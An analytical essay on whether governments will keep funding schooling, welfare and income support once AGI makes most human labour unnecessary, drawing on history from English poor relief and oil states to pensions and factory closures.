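Suppose a state spends £100,000 on a child's schooling, and as a result the child later pays £4,000 a year more in tax for 40 years. The treasury gets back £160,000. If machines take over most of the work that schooling prepares people for, the extra tax might fall to £1,000 a year, or £40,000 in total, and the treasury would lose £60,000. But the same machines may have made the treasury much richer. The state would have less financial reason to pay for schooling but could afford it more easily, so its decision would depend on what leaders and voters want besides revenue.

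Drago and Laine suggest tracking corporate taxes as a share of government revenue to tell whether the process has begun. In 2022 that share was 11.5% in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. *The Intelligence Curse* compares this with Norway, which gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia, which gets 75%. A rise towards those levels would show that a government depended less on its workers, but not that it was neglecting them, since Norwegians live very well.

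A common objection is that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine reply that the school's funding is at risk, however much parents like the teachers. This is a good reply in the case of families who can't pay fees.

*The Intelligence Curse* also accepts that incentives don't settle what a society will do, because culture and institutions can resist them for a long time. It argues that incentives usually win in the end, and one of its examples is ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of infantry, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Armies of drones might reverse this, since whoever owned them would need few soldiers. The example makes the mechanism plausible, but it is weak evidence about modern schools and hospitals. The best evidence about those is how governments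 came to pay for them.

### Factory owners and public schools

Galor and Moav (2006), in *Das Human-Kapital*, argue that European industrialists supported public schooling because it protected their profits. Better machines were more profitable when skilled people worked with them. Schooling many children a little also added more skill than schooling a few for longer, because each extra year teaches a child less than the one before. But poor parents couldn't borrow to pay for lessons, and no single firm wanted to pay. James Kitson, a Leeds ironmaster, told a parliamentary committee in 1867–68 that if manufacturers set up schools, others could "reap the benefit". Owners therefore gained from tax-funded schools, even if they paid most of the tax themselves.

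The timing in England fits this account fairly well. In 1841 only 4.9% of working men and 2.2% of working women had jobs that strictly required reading, and the state spent little on teaching people to read. At the Paris Exhibition of 1867, British manufacturers led in only 10 of the 90 classes, and many people blamed poor technical education. In 1870 the government took responsibility for providing elementary schools everywhere. The share of children aged 5 to 14 in primary school rose from 11% in 1855 to 25% in 1870 and 74% in 1900.

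Working-class voters didn't become the majority in most industrial counties until 1884, so Galor and Moav doubt that these voters forced the school reform on the rich. But a law had already nearly doubled the electorate in 1867, and some politicians wanted schools because the new voters made them nervous.

Galor and Moav's statistical test uses the House of Commons vote on the Balfour Act of 1902, which created state secondary schools. Among 455 MPs, those from counties with more skilled employment were more likely to support it. Controlling for religion, region and party cuts the estimated effect by more than half and leaves it significant only at the 10% level. Galor and Moav reply that these counties also elected more Conservatives, who mostly backed the Act, so industry may have influenced the vote partly through which party won seats.

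That is possible, but the Act also gave the Church of England a role in state education, which many other Protestants opposed. The measure of skilled employment includes banking, insurance and shops as well as engineering, so it may show that people in middle-class counties liked secondary schools, whatever their factory owners thought.

Schooling also spread where industrialists had little reason to push for it. American towns paid for their own schools, and a worker educated in one county could take a job in another, so employers gained little from lobbying for local schools. Enrolment in American public secondary schools grew 70-fold between 1870 and 1950, mainly because local communities wanted the schools.

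Landowners are a closer parallel to the owners of AI, because their income depended much less on educated workers. Galor, Moav and Vollrath (2008), in *Inequality in Land Ownership, the Emergence of Human Capital Promoting Institutions*, found that concentrated land ownership reduced spending on education in the early twentieth-century United States. In 1779, Frederick II of Prussia worried that country people who learned too much would run off to the cities to become secretaries. Landlords could lose farmhands that way, while an owner of robots would not have this reason to oppose schools but would have no financial reason to fund them either.

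### Armies, schools and taxes

Governments also wanted soldiers. In *Education and Military Rivalry*, Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues (2014) compared European countries over 150 years and a much larger group of countries since the Second World War. Primary school enrolment was higher when a country had a military rival or had recently fought a war. This might have been because schools made countries more warlike, but the result held when they looked at rivalries between a country's neighbours and third countries, which its own schools were unlikely to have caused.

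France was slow to build schools until Prussia defeated it in 1870. Many in the French elite credited Prussia's victory to its teachers. In the 1880s the education minister, Jules Ferry, abolished fees in public elementary schools and made education compulsory from ages six to thirteen. The state built 17,320 new schools, where children learned that their first duty was to defend the country.

Japan's leaders feared Western conquest and introduced four years of compulsory schooling in 1872. Many parents resented it, and crowds destroyed at least two thousand schools, mostly by burning them. Even so, primary enrolment rose from 28% of school-age children in 1873 to 98% in 1910. The state invested in people who had not asked for schooling, which is strong evidence that it wanted something from them.

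Military need also changed who paid tax. According to *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, a Stanford News interview with the political scientist Kenneth Scheve, no country took more than 10% of even the highest incomes before 1914. Some countries that raised mass armies in the First World War then adopted top rates above 70%. In *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage (2015) studied top rates in 20 countries from 1800 to 2013 and found that mobilising for a mass war was associated with a top rate 15 to 17 percentage points higher.

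The British figures show how far the burden shifted.

| Yearly income | Share taken in tax, 1913 | Share taken in tax, 1918 |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | 5.4% | 9.9% |
| £1,000 | 5.2% | 16.9% |
| £10,000 | 8.0% | 42.5% |

Scheve and Stasavage think governments taxed the rich because voters came to believe that a state that drafted the sons of the poor could fairly tax the incomes of the rich. They don't think the need for money alone explains these taxes, since the countries in the worst financial trouble weren't the ones that taxed the rich most. Canada's government announced conscription in May 1917 and introduced an income tax bill in July, after rejecting an income tax as late as April.

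This explanation is less cynical than Drago and Laine's but hardly more reassuring. The fairness argument worked because the state needed millions of conscripts, and Scheve doesn't expect it to return when drones and professional soldiers fight wars. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and found that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. The owners of AGI might have more such resources than any earlier elite.

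Wartime taxes mostly paid for weapons, though, so a high top rate isn't itself an investment in people. Public schooling has also outlasted the conscript armies it was partly meant to supply. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and both still fund schooling for every child. But they also kept needing educated workers, so we can't tell from their example what would happen if that need disappeared too.

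### Schooling as social control

A government may want schools even if it needs neither workers nor soldiers. In *Education or Indoctrination?*, Paglayan (2022) argues that rulers expanded schooling after mass violence to teach children to obey. The paper covers 40 European and Latin American countries from 1828 to 2015. Where a civil war had set the population against the state, primary enrolment eventually rose by about 11 percentage points more than it otherwise would have. Paglayan later extended the records to 42 countries for a book. According to Review of Democracy's *Is Education Always a Form of Dominance?* (2025), the book also covers more recent governments that feared uprisings and invested in schools for indoctrination.

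If Paglayan is right, mass unemployment would give a state more reason to run schools, because it would have more reason to fear a revolt. Drago and Laine expect that motive to fade as well, since surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless. A school built to teach obedience would be weak evidence that a government cared about its pupils, though they might still learn to read, as French and Japanese children did.

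### Voters, churches and reformers

Votes seem to have mattered less than one might expect. Scheve and Stasavage found no evidence that extending the vote raised top tax rates. Aghion and colleagues found that, after accounting for military rivalry, democracies invested less in primary education than other countries, though they responded more strongly to a threat. The published version, *Education and military rivalry* (2019), describes these results as associations. The results cover only primary schooling, so they don't show that voters are indifferent to universities or hospitals.

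The United States is the main exception. Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools* points out that almost all white men there could vote by the 1830s, when the movement for public schools began. The Civil War didn't lead to the kind of centralised school-building that internal conflicts brought elsewhere. In the South, newly enfranchised Black citizens pressed for schools, and the states set up their first basic systems. Southern states later took the vote away from most Black men and spent far less on Black children's schools than on white children's. Black Southerners lost much of what the vote had won them, even though the South still depended on their labour.

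Churches ran many of the first schools in Europe, long before factories needed workers who could read. Galor and Moav cite research showing that Swedes before 1850 were better educated than Sweden's economy could explain. The Lutheran church wanted every household there to read scripture. Religion could also hold schooling back. In the 1860s, the church's influence over rural French people helped defeat a plan for better schools.

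Humanitarian reformers found it harder to get results when their demands were expensive. British laws of 1802 and 1833 required some factory owners to provide schooling for the children they employed, but the state enforced the laws badly and few factory schools opened. Galor and Moav suggest that later campaigns against child labour, led mainly by unions, may have succeeded only because industrialists were resisting less.

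If the economy grew tenfold after AGI, a government could fund today's schools and clinics with a much smaller share of its revenue, and even mildly compassionate leaders might choose to do so. Drago and Laine's weakest assumption is that leaders have no compassion, since governments already pay for the care of dying patients who will never work or fight again. But history does support Drago and Laine's main premise. Governments expanded schooling fastest when they wanted something from the pupils, and there is no example yet of a modern state that wanted nothing from its people.

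### Skills that nobody expects to need

Investment in people can fall before AI does their work. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". Firms and individuals stop paying for skills that they expect machines to replace, and put the money into AI instead. With fewer skilled people available, employers have more reason to use AI, so the expectation of replacement helps bring it about.

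A trainee accountant might cost her firm £30,000 more than she produces in her first year, then produce £10,000 a year more than she costs. The firm would need three years after her training to recover its money. If it expected software to do her job two years after she finished training, it wouldn't hire her, even if no software could do the job yet.

A student has to guess further ahead, because a degree that costs £60,000 in fees and lost pay and adds £5,000 a year to earnings takes twelve years to pay for itself. Parents may pay for it anyway because they value education for its own sake. A family that has to borrow will find it harder to take that risk, so poorer children would probably give up such courses first.

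If too many people avoid accountancy and the software arrives late, accountants become scarce and their pay rises, which draws students back. American horse breeders never saw such a recovery because tractors kept improving. People can also invest in other skills. Pay outside office work rises in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, so training as an electrician instead of a programmer may be a good choice for a teenager.

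### Whether firms will hire fewer beginners

Drago and Laine expect large office-based firms to cut staff from the most junior level up, a process they call "pyramid replacement". They imagine a company in 2030 that can rent an AI system to do a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. Mass dismissals would be risky and unpopular, so most firms would start by hiring fewer beginners. They would later stop hiring beginners altogether, then lay off more senior staff as the systems improved. Regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow this down, and firms that sell prestige or personal relationships might keep their senior staff for a long time.

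This prediction isn't based on hiring data, and Sam Altman is glad to have been wrong about a similar one. A fall in the hiring of beginners wouldn't be enough to confirm it, because firms also hire fewer people when they expect weak sales or borrowing is expensive. Better evidence would be a fall concentrated in jobs that AI can do, at firms that were still growing and keeping their experienced staff.

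If firms do stop training beginners, they will eventually run short of experienced people. Each firm can hope to hire experts another firm trained, which is Kitson's problem again. Catalini and colleagues expect that experts will be needed to check AI systems' work, so a hiring freeze that saves money now could leave nobody able to check it in fifteen years.

Students' choices are hard to interpret too. Fewer might study programming because they expect AI to do the work, or because jobs are scarce for some other reason. They might also have switched to another subject. A fall in enrolment across most subjects, while the number of school-leavers stayed stable, would be much stronger evidence that families no longer expected education to pay.

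### Neglect without ill will

Governments could also cut investment in people without deciding to. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) describes how this might happen through "policy myopia", the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slow problems that may do more harm. Sahoo expects AI systems that compete for people's attention to worsen this tendency by promoting whatever causes the most outrage.

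Ministries would then devote their money and their best analysts to one emergency after another. The people who plan ahead would leave, and the remaining officials would rely more on AI systems because human deliberation looked slow and expensive. Eventually nobody in the ministry would know enough to challenge the systems' advice. Elections would continue but decide less and less. All of this could happen without malice, as in the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

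In Sahoo's simulations, within 15 to 20 years people's ability to govern falls too far to recover. The decline takes 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to challenge AI decisions and budgets account for long-term harm. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, and Sahoo has no data on real governments to test them against. The simulations show that the process is coherent, but they don't show that it is likely.

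A simpler version of this already happens. If a government fixes a fund for retraining adults at £1 billion a year and prices rise by 3% annually, the fund loses about a quarter of its real value in ten years. This happens without any minister having to propose a cut, and few voters will notice.

Short-sightedness can also protect spending on people. Parents and patients notice at once when a school or clinic closes, so a politician who thinks only about the next election has a strong reason to keep both open. Spending is most at risk when its benefits arrive late and the people a cut would hurt don't know who they are, as with training places for people who haven't yet lost their jobs.

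## How societies have treated people whose work was not needed

Many states have supported people whose work they did not need. Oil-rich monarchies pay for the schooling of citizens who contribute little to the budget. English parishes supported elderly widows for centuries, and modern democracies spend heavily on the retired. Other people lost their support or never had any. Comparing the two groups gives a rough test of the intelligence curse, the argument that governments stop looking after people they no longer profit from.

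### Oil and democracy

A rentier state gets its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people, and pumping oil takes few workers. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviews hundreds of studies on whether such wealth harms government. One of the strongest findings is that oil helps authoritarian governments stay in power. When the review appeared, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become a democracy since 1960.

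The usual explanation is the "rentier effect". A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and still pay for public services and favours to supporters, and people who pay little tax are less inclined to demand a say. A field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia supports the claim about taxpayers. Villagers in the taxation group monitored their officials more closely, but those in the windfall group didn't.

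Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that the apparent link between oil and authoritarian rule might not be causal. Countries differ in lasting ways that are hard to measure, and one with a long history of harsh rule might have had a dictator with or without oil. So they followed individual countries from 1800 to 2006 and found no systematic tendency for oil to make a country less democratic.

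Andersen and Ross replied that this long record combines two different periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and collected the money themselves. From 1960 to 1979, oil states were as likely as other states to become democracies. After 1979, according to Ross, states without oil were almost three times as likely to do so as oil states. Adding one variable for the years after 1980 to Haber and Menaldo's models overturns their result. Later researchers also found that a critical part of the analysis left out 51 autocracies, including every oil-rich state that had never become democratic.

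The two sides were partly measuring different things. A sudden rise in oil income seems to make little difference to democracy, while high oil income over many years helps a dictator stay in power. That may be because he needs time to build up reserves and a system for handing out money. The evidence doesn't come from experiments on whole countries, but it is strong for an effect since about 1980.

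The evidence is less clear for existing democracies. Some studies find that oil makes them more stable, and others find no effect. Ross mentions a smaller group of studies that find oil stabilises rich democracies with strong institutions and weakens accountability in poor ones.

Oil gave rulers independence only after they had taken control of the profits. If most of the profit from AI went to a few companies in the United States and China, other governments would be closer to the position of an oil state in 1960, before it controlled its oil profits. They would lose taxes on wages without gaining a new source of income, so they might want to support people but be unable to afford it.

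### Are people in oil states poor?

Losing political influence is different from losing food or schooling, but Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) do not distinguish between them in *Position*, a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI models. They write that most citizens of resource-rich states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman "live in abject poverty", and that a core reason is these states' lack of incentive to look after them.

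This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Ross has little doubt that Saudi Arabia is far richer than it would have been without oil. When the United Nations ranked countries by their improvement in health, schooling and income between 1970 and 2010, Oman came first and Saudi Arabia fifth. Venezuela is a better example, since recent surveys have found most households in poverty. But Venezuela also depended on oil during the decades when it was among the richest countries in Latin America, so dependence on oil can't be the whole explanation.

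Research across many countries supports the same conclusion. One study that Ross reviews found that autocracies with more non-tax income spent more on social programmes, while democracies used such income to reduce taxes on the elite. An autocrat with independent income needs his people's taxes less, but he still wants them to stay quiet and can afford to pay for it.

The table compares four oil producers. Oil output figures are approximate and for 2024. Life expectancies are recent UN estimates, except Alaska's, which is the official US figure for 2020.

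| | Barrels per person per year | Life expectancy | Schooling | Transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 120 | 83 | Free through university | Pensions and disability benefits for all residents who qualify |
| Alaska | 210 | 77 | Free to the end of secondary school | Yearly dividend to nearly every resident, $1,000 in 2025 |
| Saudi Arabia | 90 | 79 | Free through university for citizens | Cash for poorer citizens, and many government jobs |
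| Nigeria | 2 | 54 | More than ten million children out of school | Very little |

At $80 a barrel, Nigeria's two barrels of oil per person would bring in $160 a year, even if extraction cost nothing and nobody stole any of the money. The country is otherwise poor, so its government could not fund public services like Norway's, however much it cared about its people.

Theft makes this worse. In Brazil, towns with higher oil revenue reported spending more on public services, but much of the money went missing, probably through patronage and embezzlement. In São Tomé and Príncipe, households perceived much more corruption after the country discovered oil. For countries with moderate oil wealth, such as Nigeria, Ross says it isn't obvious whether oil has raised or lowered incomes overall.

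Norway, an example optimists like to cite, shows that a government can handle a windfall well while it still depends on its workers. Most Norwegian adults have jobs and pay substantial taxes, and the country was already a democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil in 1969. Its experience therefore provides little evidence about how societies treat people whose work isn't needed.

Alaska's dividend is closer to what people might receive after AGI, because residents get it whether or not they work. It has also been easy to cut. After oil prices fell, the state had no income tax to fall back on, and in 2016 the governor roughly halved the payment. Legislators have argued over the amount every year since. The $1,000 paid in 2025 matched the first dividend in 1982, but was worth less than a third as much after inflation. Nearly every voter receives the dividend, but that didn't protect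 it when schools and other services competed for the same money.

### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

Saudi Arabia's average combines citizens and foreigners, who are treated very differently. The 2022 census counted 32.2 million residents, of whom 13.4 million were foreigners. In Qatar, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners. Migrants put up the buildings, drive the lorries, clean the houses and do much of the skilled work in private firms. They are usually allowed to stay only while they have a job. They often earn far more than they would at home, but mostly can't claim the free university places, housing help and cash that citizens receive.

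The Gulf states give citizens more support than migrant workers, even though their economies need the migrants more. A building site would close within a day if its migrant workers left, while many citizens hold government jobs that exist partly to share out the oil money. Citizens get this support because the state recognises them as members and its rulers want their loyalty. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits.

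This is the strongest historical evidence against the idea that support always follows economic need. But it gives people outside the favoured group no reason to expect support, and a ruler can change who belongs to that group. Kuwait has about 100,000 stateless residents, known as Bidoon, who lack many of the services that citizens get, though many come from families who have lived there for generations. Since 2024, Kuwait has also taken citizenship away from tens of thousands of people. Citizens who can't vote have little defence against such a decision, and reducing their number would leave more oil money per citizen.

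### Poor relief in England before 1834

From 1601, English law required each parish to tax property and use the money to support people who couldn't support themselves. In the seventeenth century, most recipients were elderly people, orphans, or widows with young children, according to Boyer, an economist at Cornell University. About two thirds of the money went to weekly pensions. Between 1696 and 1750, spending per head of population rose by 84% after inflation, largely because pensions grew, especially for the elderly. Few of these people would do much paid work again, and hardly any could vote.

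The amounts were small, however. The table gives Peter Lindert's estimates of relief as a share of GDP, which Boyer reports.

| | 1748–50 | 1776 | 1803 | 1821 | 1831 | 1841 | 1861 | 1881 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief, % of GDP | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Much of the rise in poor relief after 1750 went to men who were fit to work, mainly in the grain-growing south and east of England. By 1802–03, parishes were relieving 22.6% of the people in Sussex but only 6.7% in industrial Lancashire. Fewer than one in ten of the Sussex recipients were disabled or over 60.

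Southern labourers had become poorer. Their real wages fell by 19% between about 1770 and 1795, and their wives and children were losing work in hand spinning. But relief was also useful to farmers, who needed many workers at harvest and few in winter, and had to stop them from leaving for good in between.

Suppose a labourer will stay in the village for £30 a year. A farmer who employs him all year pays the full £30. If the farmer dismisses him for the winter, the farmer might pay £24 in wages and the parish £6 in relief. Farmers who hire labour pay perhaps half of the parish tax, so together they pay £27 for the labourer. Shopkeepers, craftsmen and small family farmers, who employ nobody, pay the other £3.

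Large farmers could arrange this because they controlled the parish. An 1818 law gave the largest property holders up to six votes each in parish elections. In an article for Econlib, Boyer describes part of the increase in relief as a subsidy to these farmers. In the north and west, where livestock needed looking after all year, farmers gained little by laying men off, and fewer able-bodied men received relief. The historian Steven King instead attributes the regional differences to different attitudes towards welfare.

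On Boyer's account, farmers supported labourers who were idle in January because they wanted them back in August, so England's most generous period is partly evidence that employers support people they need. The widows and orphans of the seventeenth century are a better precedent for people nobody expects to employ. They show that a society can support such people for generations, at least when they are few and supporting them costs about 1% of GDP.

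### Riots and relief

Parishes may also have given relief to prevent unrest. Matthew Hale, a former Lord Chief Justice, warned in a work published in 1683 that where there are many very poor people, the rich can't safely stay rich for long. Greif and Iyigun (2013) tested this idea in *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?* using records from 39 English counties. They found that more generous relief reduced food riots from the late seventeenth century until about 1800, after which the effect faded.

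Generous counties might have been calmer for other reasons. To allow for this, Greif and Iyigun predicted each county's relief from its usable land and from how many people it had lost to the Black Death in the fourteenth century, and got a similar result. The check isn't perfect, because usable land could also affect unrest through the price of bread. Still, contemporaries connected relief with disruption from machines. The writer Frederick Eden argued in 1797 that relief should soften the harm to displaced workers so that the country could keep the machines. Of 101 major riots and protests between 1770 and 1806, 13 were against new technology.

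Unrest doesn't reliably lead to more generous support. In the Captain Swing riots of 1830–31, farm labourers in southern England demanded higher wages and broke threshing machines. The government responded with a Royal Commission on the Poor Laws, which led to a large cut in poor relief.

### The cut of 1834

The Commission argued that relief made labourers idle, and proposed that able-bodied people and their families should get help only inside workhouses, where conditions would be worse than those of the lowest-paid labourer. Parliament adopted much of this in the Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834. Many parishes kept paying people at home because workhouses were expensive, but relief spending per head still fell by 43% between 1831 and 1841, after adjusting for inflation. Econlib attributes most of the fall to changes in how officials ran the system rather than to a drop in poverty.

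Lindert connects the cut with a change in who could vote. *Interpreting the Puzzles of Early Poor Relief* (2009), a chapter in his history of social spending, *Growing Public*, explains the rise and fall of relief by electoral democracy, local control and economic self-interest. The Reform Act of 1832 had given many middle-class men the vote. They had more reason than the landed elite to oppose relief, because they paid tax towards it but employed few farm labourers and didn't expect to need it themselves. Lindert also thinks relief depended on how likely labourers were to leave or stop cooperating, since employers had most reason to pay for it when that risk was high.

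So extending the vote can reduce support if it reaches the people who pay for that support but not the people who receive it. This seriously weakens the case that democracy alone would protect people after AGI. An electorate made up mostly of recipients would have an interest in maintaining support, but the recipients would have to keep the vote. Until 1918, a British man who accepted poor relief could lose his right to vote. *Suffering from Suffrage* (Andersen, Jensen and Rasmussen, 2021) examines such rules, which it calls citizenship disqualification, and questions the common assumption that welfare rights simply followed democracy in Europe.

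The rule that relief must be worse than the lowest wage would be disastrous if machines set that wage. The letter-writer in the earlier example earned £2 a day in competition with a machine. Under the 1834 rule, relief would have to be worth less than £2 a day, however rich the country was. Many modern benefit systems have a milder version of this rule, because governments want work to pay better than benefits. Such a rule makes sense only while there are jobs that pay enough to live on.

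Parishes tightened relief again in the 1870s, this time without a new law. The number of people receiving relief at home fell by a third in five years, but many of them were still poor. In York, 3,451 people received relief during 1900, while the social researcher Seebohm Rowntree classed 7,230 as living in primary poverty. By then most workers thought it shameful to apply for relief.

Britain provided more relief in the next period of mass unemployment. Between 1922 and 1938, an average of 1.38 million people were on relief, almost twice as many as in 1914, and spending per head in 1936 was 2.7 times its 1841 level after inflation. Most recipients got relief at home rather than in a workhouse. By this time almost all adults could vote, millions of them had reason to fear unemployment, and the government had extended unemployment insurance to most workers. Britain was also much richer, so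 the vote can't fully explain the increase.

### Why rich democracies pay for pensions

At its peak, poor relief took 2.7% of English GDP. The rich democracies of the OECD now spend an average of about 8% of GDP on public pensions for old people and survivors (Italy spends about 16%), and roughly another 2% on benefits for disability, sickness and work injuries. Governments pay for all this knowing that most of the recipients will never work again.

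Older people vote in large numbers, which makes pensions risky for politicians to cut. But votes can't be the only reason governments pay pensions. Otto von Bismarck's Germany introduced them for old and disabled workers in 1889, when the elected parliament could not remove the government. Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin found in a 2004 study that democracies spent about the same share of income on pensions as comparable non-democracies. If most adults lived on transfers, their votes could be decisive in a country where elections still determined policy. Those votes would have less influence if the owners of AI could move their income abroad or sway what governments did between elections.

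Pensioners also feel that they have paid for their pensions, and this belief is politically powerful even though it is often untrue in a legal sense. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no property right to Social Security payments, and most public systems use today's contributions to pay today's pensioners. The belief would protect a fifty-year-old who lost her job to AI after thirty years of contributions, but her grandson might never have a job in which to contribute anything. A government would have to base his right to support on something else, such as citizenship.

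The contributions themselves would run out much sooner. If three workers support one pensioner on half of average pay, each gives up about 17% of their pay. If one worker had to support three people at that rate, the bill would be 150% of the worker's pay. Pensions today therefore show that democracies will transfer a lot of money, but support for most adults would have to come from the income of land and machines instead of from wages.

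Family ties and self-interest make this spending popular among the people who pay for it. A worker whose mother has a state pension doesn't have to support her, and he expects to be old himself. These motives might grow stronger during a gradual transition, since most people with jobs would have a close relative without one. They would weaken if a small group came to own nearly everything, because the owners' relatives would be well provided for and the owners would have no reason to expect to need public support.

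That leaves moral duty, and the best evidence for it is the treatment of people disabled from birth. Many have never paid contributions, and some can't vote or protest, yet every rich democracy supports them. Even the harsh report of 1834 said that letting people starve was "repugnant to the common sentiments of mankind". But this duty has usually guaranteed only a minimum standard of living, and taxpayers have been much more generous to people who can't work than to those they suspect of not wanting to. If there were no jobs, that suspicion would be pointless, though it might take a long time to fade.

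Britain's recent argument over disability benefits shows how these motives work together. In July 2025 the government dropped plans to make its main disability payment harder to get, after its own MPs rebelled. But it went ahead with roughly halving a separate health payment for most new claimants from April 2026, while protecting people who already received it. Future claimants didn't yet know they would need the payment, so they couldn't lobby their MPs.

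### What happens when a plant closes

Factory towns are a less reassuring precedent, because working-age people there lost their jobs while the country around them stayed rich. Industrial robots caused some of these losses. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied American local labour markets from 1990 to 2007 and estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by about 0.4% and the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points. Robots also replaced manufacturing jobs in Germany, but according to Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, new jobs in services made up for them.

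David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that in American places hit by Chinese imports, public transfers replaced only about a tenth of lost earnings. Much of the increase in transfers came through disability, retirement and medical programmes, which weren't designed for people who had lost a factory job. Local services can suffer too, because American towns pay for schools partly from local taxes, and a factory closure cuts that revenue just as more families need help. English parishes had the same weakness, because each had to support its own poor by taxing local property.

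Some of the harm was fatal. A 2020 study by Atheendar Venkataramani and colleagues found that five years after an American car plant closed, deaths from opioid overdoses among working-age adults nearby were 85% higher than in similar counties whose plants had stayed open. In 2022, Rourke O'Brien, Elizabeth Bair and Venkataramani linked each additional robot per thousand workers to about eight more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54. The link was weaker in states with more generous unemployment benefits and public health insurance, which suggests that money and medical care prevented some deaths.

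Benefits may not be enough to protect people who lose their jobs. Sweden has a far stronger safety net than the United States, but Marcus Eliason and Donald Storrie found that Swedish men who lost their jobs when workplaces closed in the late 1980s were 44% more likely to die in the next four years than similar men who hadn't. They found no such increase among women. Most men of working age have a low risk of dying, so this meant few additional deaths, but losing a job evidently does damage that benefits don't repair. Perhaps it would do less if nearly everyone had stopped working and nobody felt singled out. Studies of factory closures can't show whether this is true, because people who lost their jobs could still compare themselves with neighbours who had work.

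The cases in the table differ in many ways at once, so we can't tell from any one of them which factor caused the outcome. Fear of unrest, for example, has led to both generosity and cuts.

| Condition | Support held or grew | Support was cut or missing |
|---|---|---|
| The state recognises people as members | Citizens of Gulf monarchies | Gulf migrant workers and Kuwait's stateless residents |
| There is enough income per person | Norway and Saudi Arabia | Nigeria |
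| Voters expect to need support themselves | Britain between the wars; modern pensions | England in 1834, when ratepayers could vote and labourers couldn't |
| Employers will want the workers back | Farm labourers in southern England before 1834 | American workers after a permanent plant closure |
| Rulers fear unrest | Eighteenth-century England; Saudi Arabia in 2011 | England after the riots of 1830–31 |
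| People already receive the support or believe they have earned it | Pensioners; existing disability claimants in Britain | New British claimants from 2026 |
| The money comes from a broad and steady source | National pension systems | Alaska's dividend after oil prices fell |

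## Ownership, taxes and reserved resources as ways to support people

If wages stop covering the cost of living, people could live on what they own, on money that governments collect from owners, or on land and energy that the law reserves for them. Each source has to provide enough to live on, and has to keep doing so after people can no longer bargain by refusing to do useful work.

### Living on property

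In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse while most people become much richer. They are hardly neutral, since they wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible, but anyone can check their arithmetic. They write that if US output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay out over $150,000 per adult per year. Paying about 270 million adults that much would take some $40 trillion a year, or an eighth of the enlarged economy. Federal taxes already take about a sixth of GDP, so the government could afford the payments if revenue kept pace with output and it spent little on anything else.

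Keeping everyone at today's standard of living would take less. The table sets today's output at 100 and uses three assumptions: output grows to 1,000, the poorer half of households do 30% of household spending, and a third of all household spending goes on food, housing and energy.

| What people would receive | Amount | Share of the larger output |
|---|---|---|
| Today's household consumption | 68 | 6.8% |
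| The same, plus today's government services | 85 | 8.5% |
| Both, if food, housing and energy became three times as expensive | 130 | 13% |
| Today's consumption of the poorer half only | 20 | 2% |

Barnett and colleagues think that even a small amount of capital would probably pay for a comfortable retirement, since it would be a claim on a far larger economy. But many people own almost nothing. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites American Gini scores of 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for share ownership, on a scale where 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything. The Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances found that 42% of families owned no shares, even through a fund or retirement account. The Fed estimates that the poorer half of households hold about 2.5% of the country's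 wealth and 1% of its shares.

If all 1,000 units of output went to owners in proportion to their wealth, the poorer half would receive 25, slightly more than the 20 they consume now. If output were divided in proportion to share ownership instead, they would receive 10. The second figure is probably more realistic, because much of these households' wealth is in houses and cars, which don't earn a share of AI companies' profits. Both figures are averages, and a family with no property would get nothing.

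People could buy shares while they still have wages, but most can't buy many. Someone who earns $60,000 a year and saves 3.8% of it for ten years has $22,800 to invest. If shares bought with that money then rose tenfold and paid 5% a year, they would yield $11,400 a year, which few Americans could live on.

Income from property has the advantage of not depending on whether the owner is useful to anyone. But it can end if the owner sells the property during an illness, or if owners lose control of what they own, as Beren expects. Barnett and colleagues accept that people who have only their wages might starve, and they rely on governments to prevent this.

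### Taxes on rent

A government that wants to support people without slowing the economy would start by taxing rent. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) distinguish rent from the normal return, the minimum an investor needs to earn to make an investment. A field that brings in £1,000 a year will still be there if the government takes £800. The owner can't pass the tax on, because the tenant already pays as much as the field is worth to him, and leaving it empty would lose the owner the other £200. But if a new machine would earn only the £10 a year an investor needs, and tax would take £8 of that, nobody will build it.

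Korinek and Stiglitz are hopeful about compensating workers because a tax on the gains that landowners make from automation doesn't reduce the supply of land.

They make a similar argument for the short run. If new machines cost workers £50 million in wages and the owners of existing factories gain the same amount without doing anything to earn it, a tax can return the money to the workers. But the tax office would have to tell old factories from new ones, and investors would have to believe that their next factory would be safe from the tax. Otherwise they would build less.

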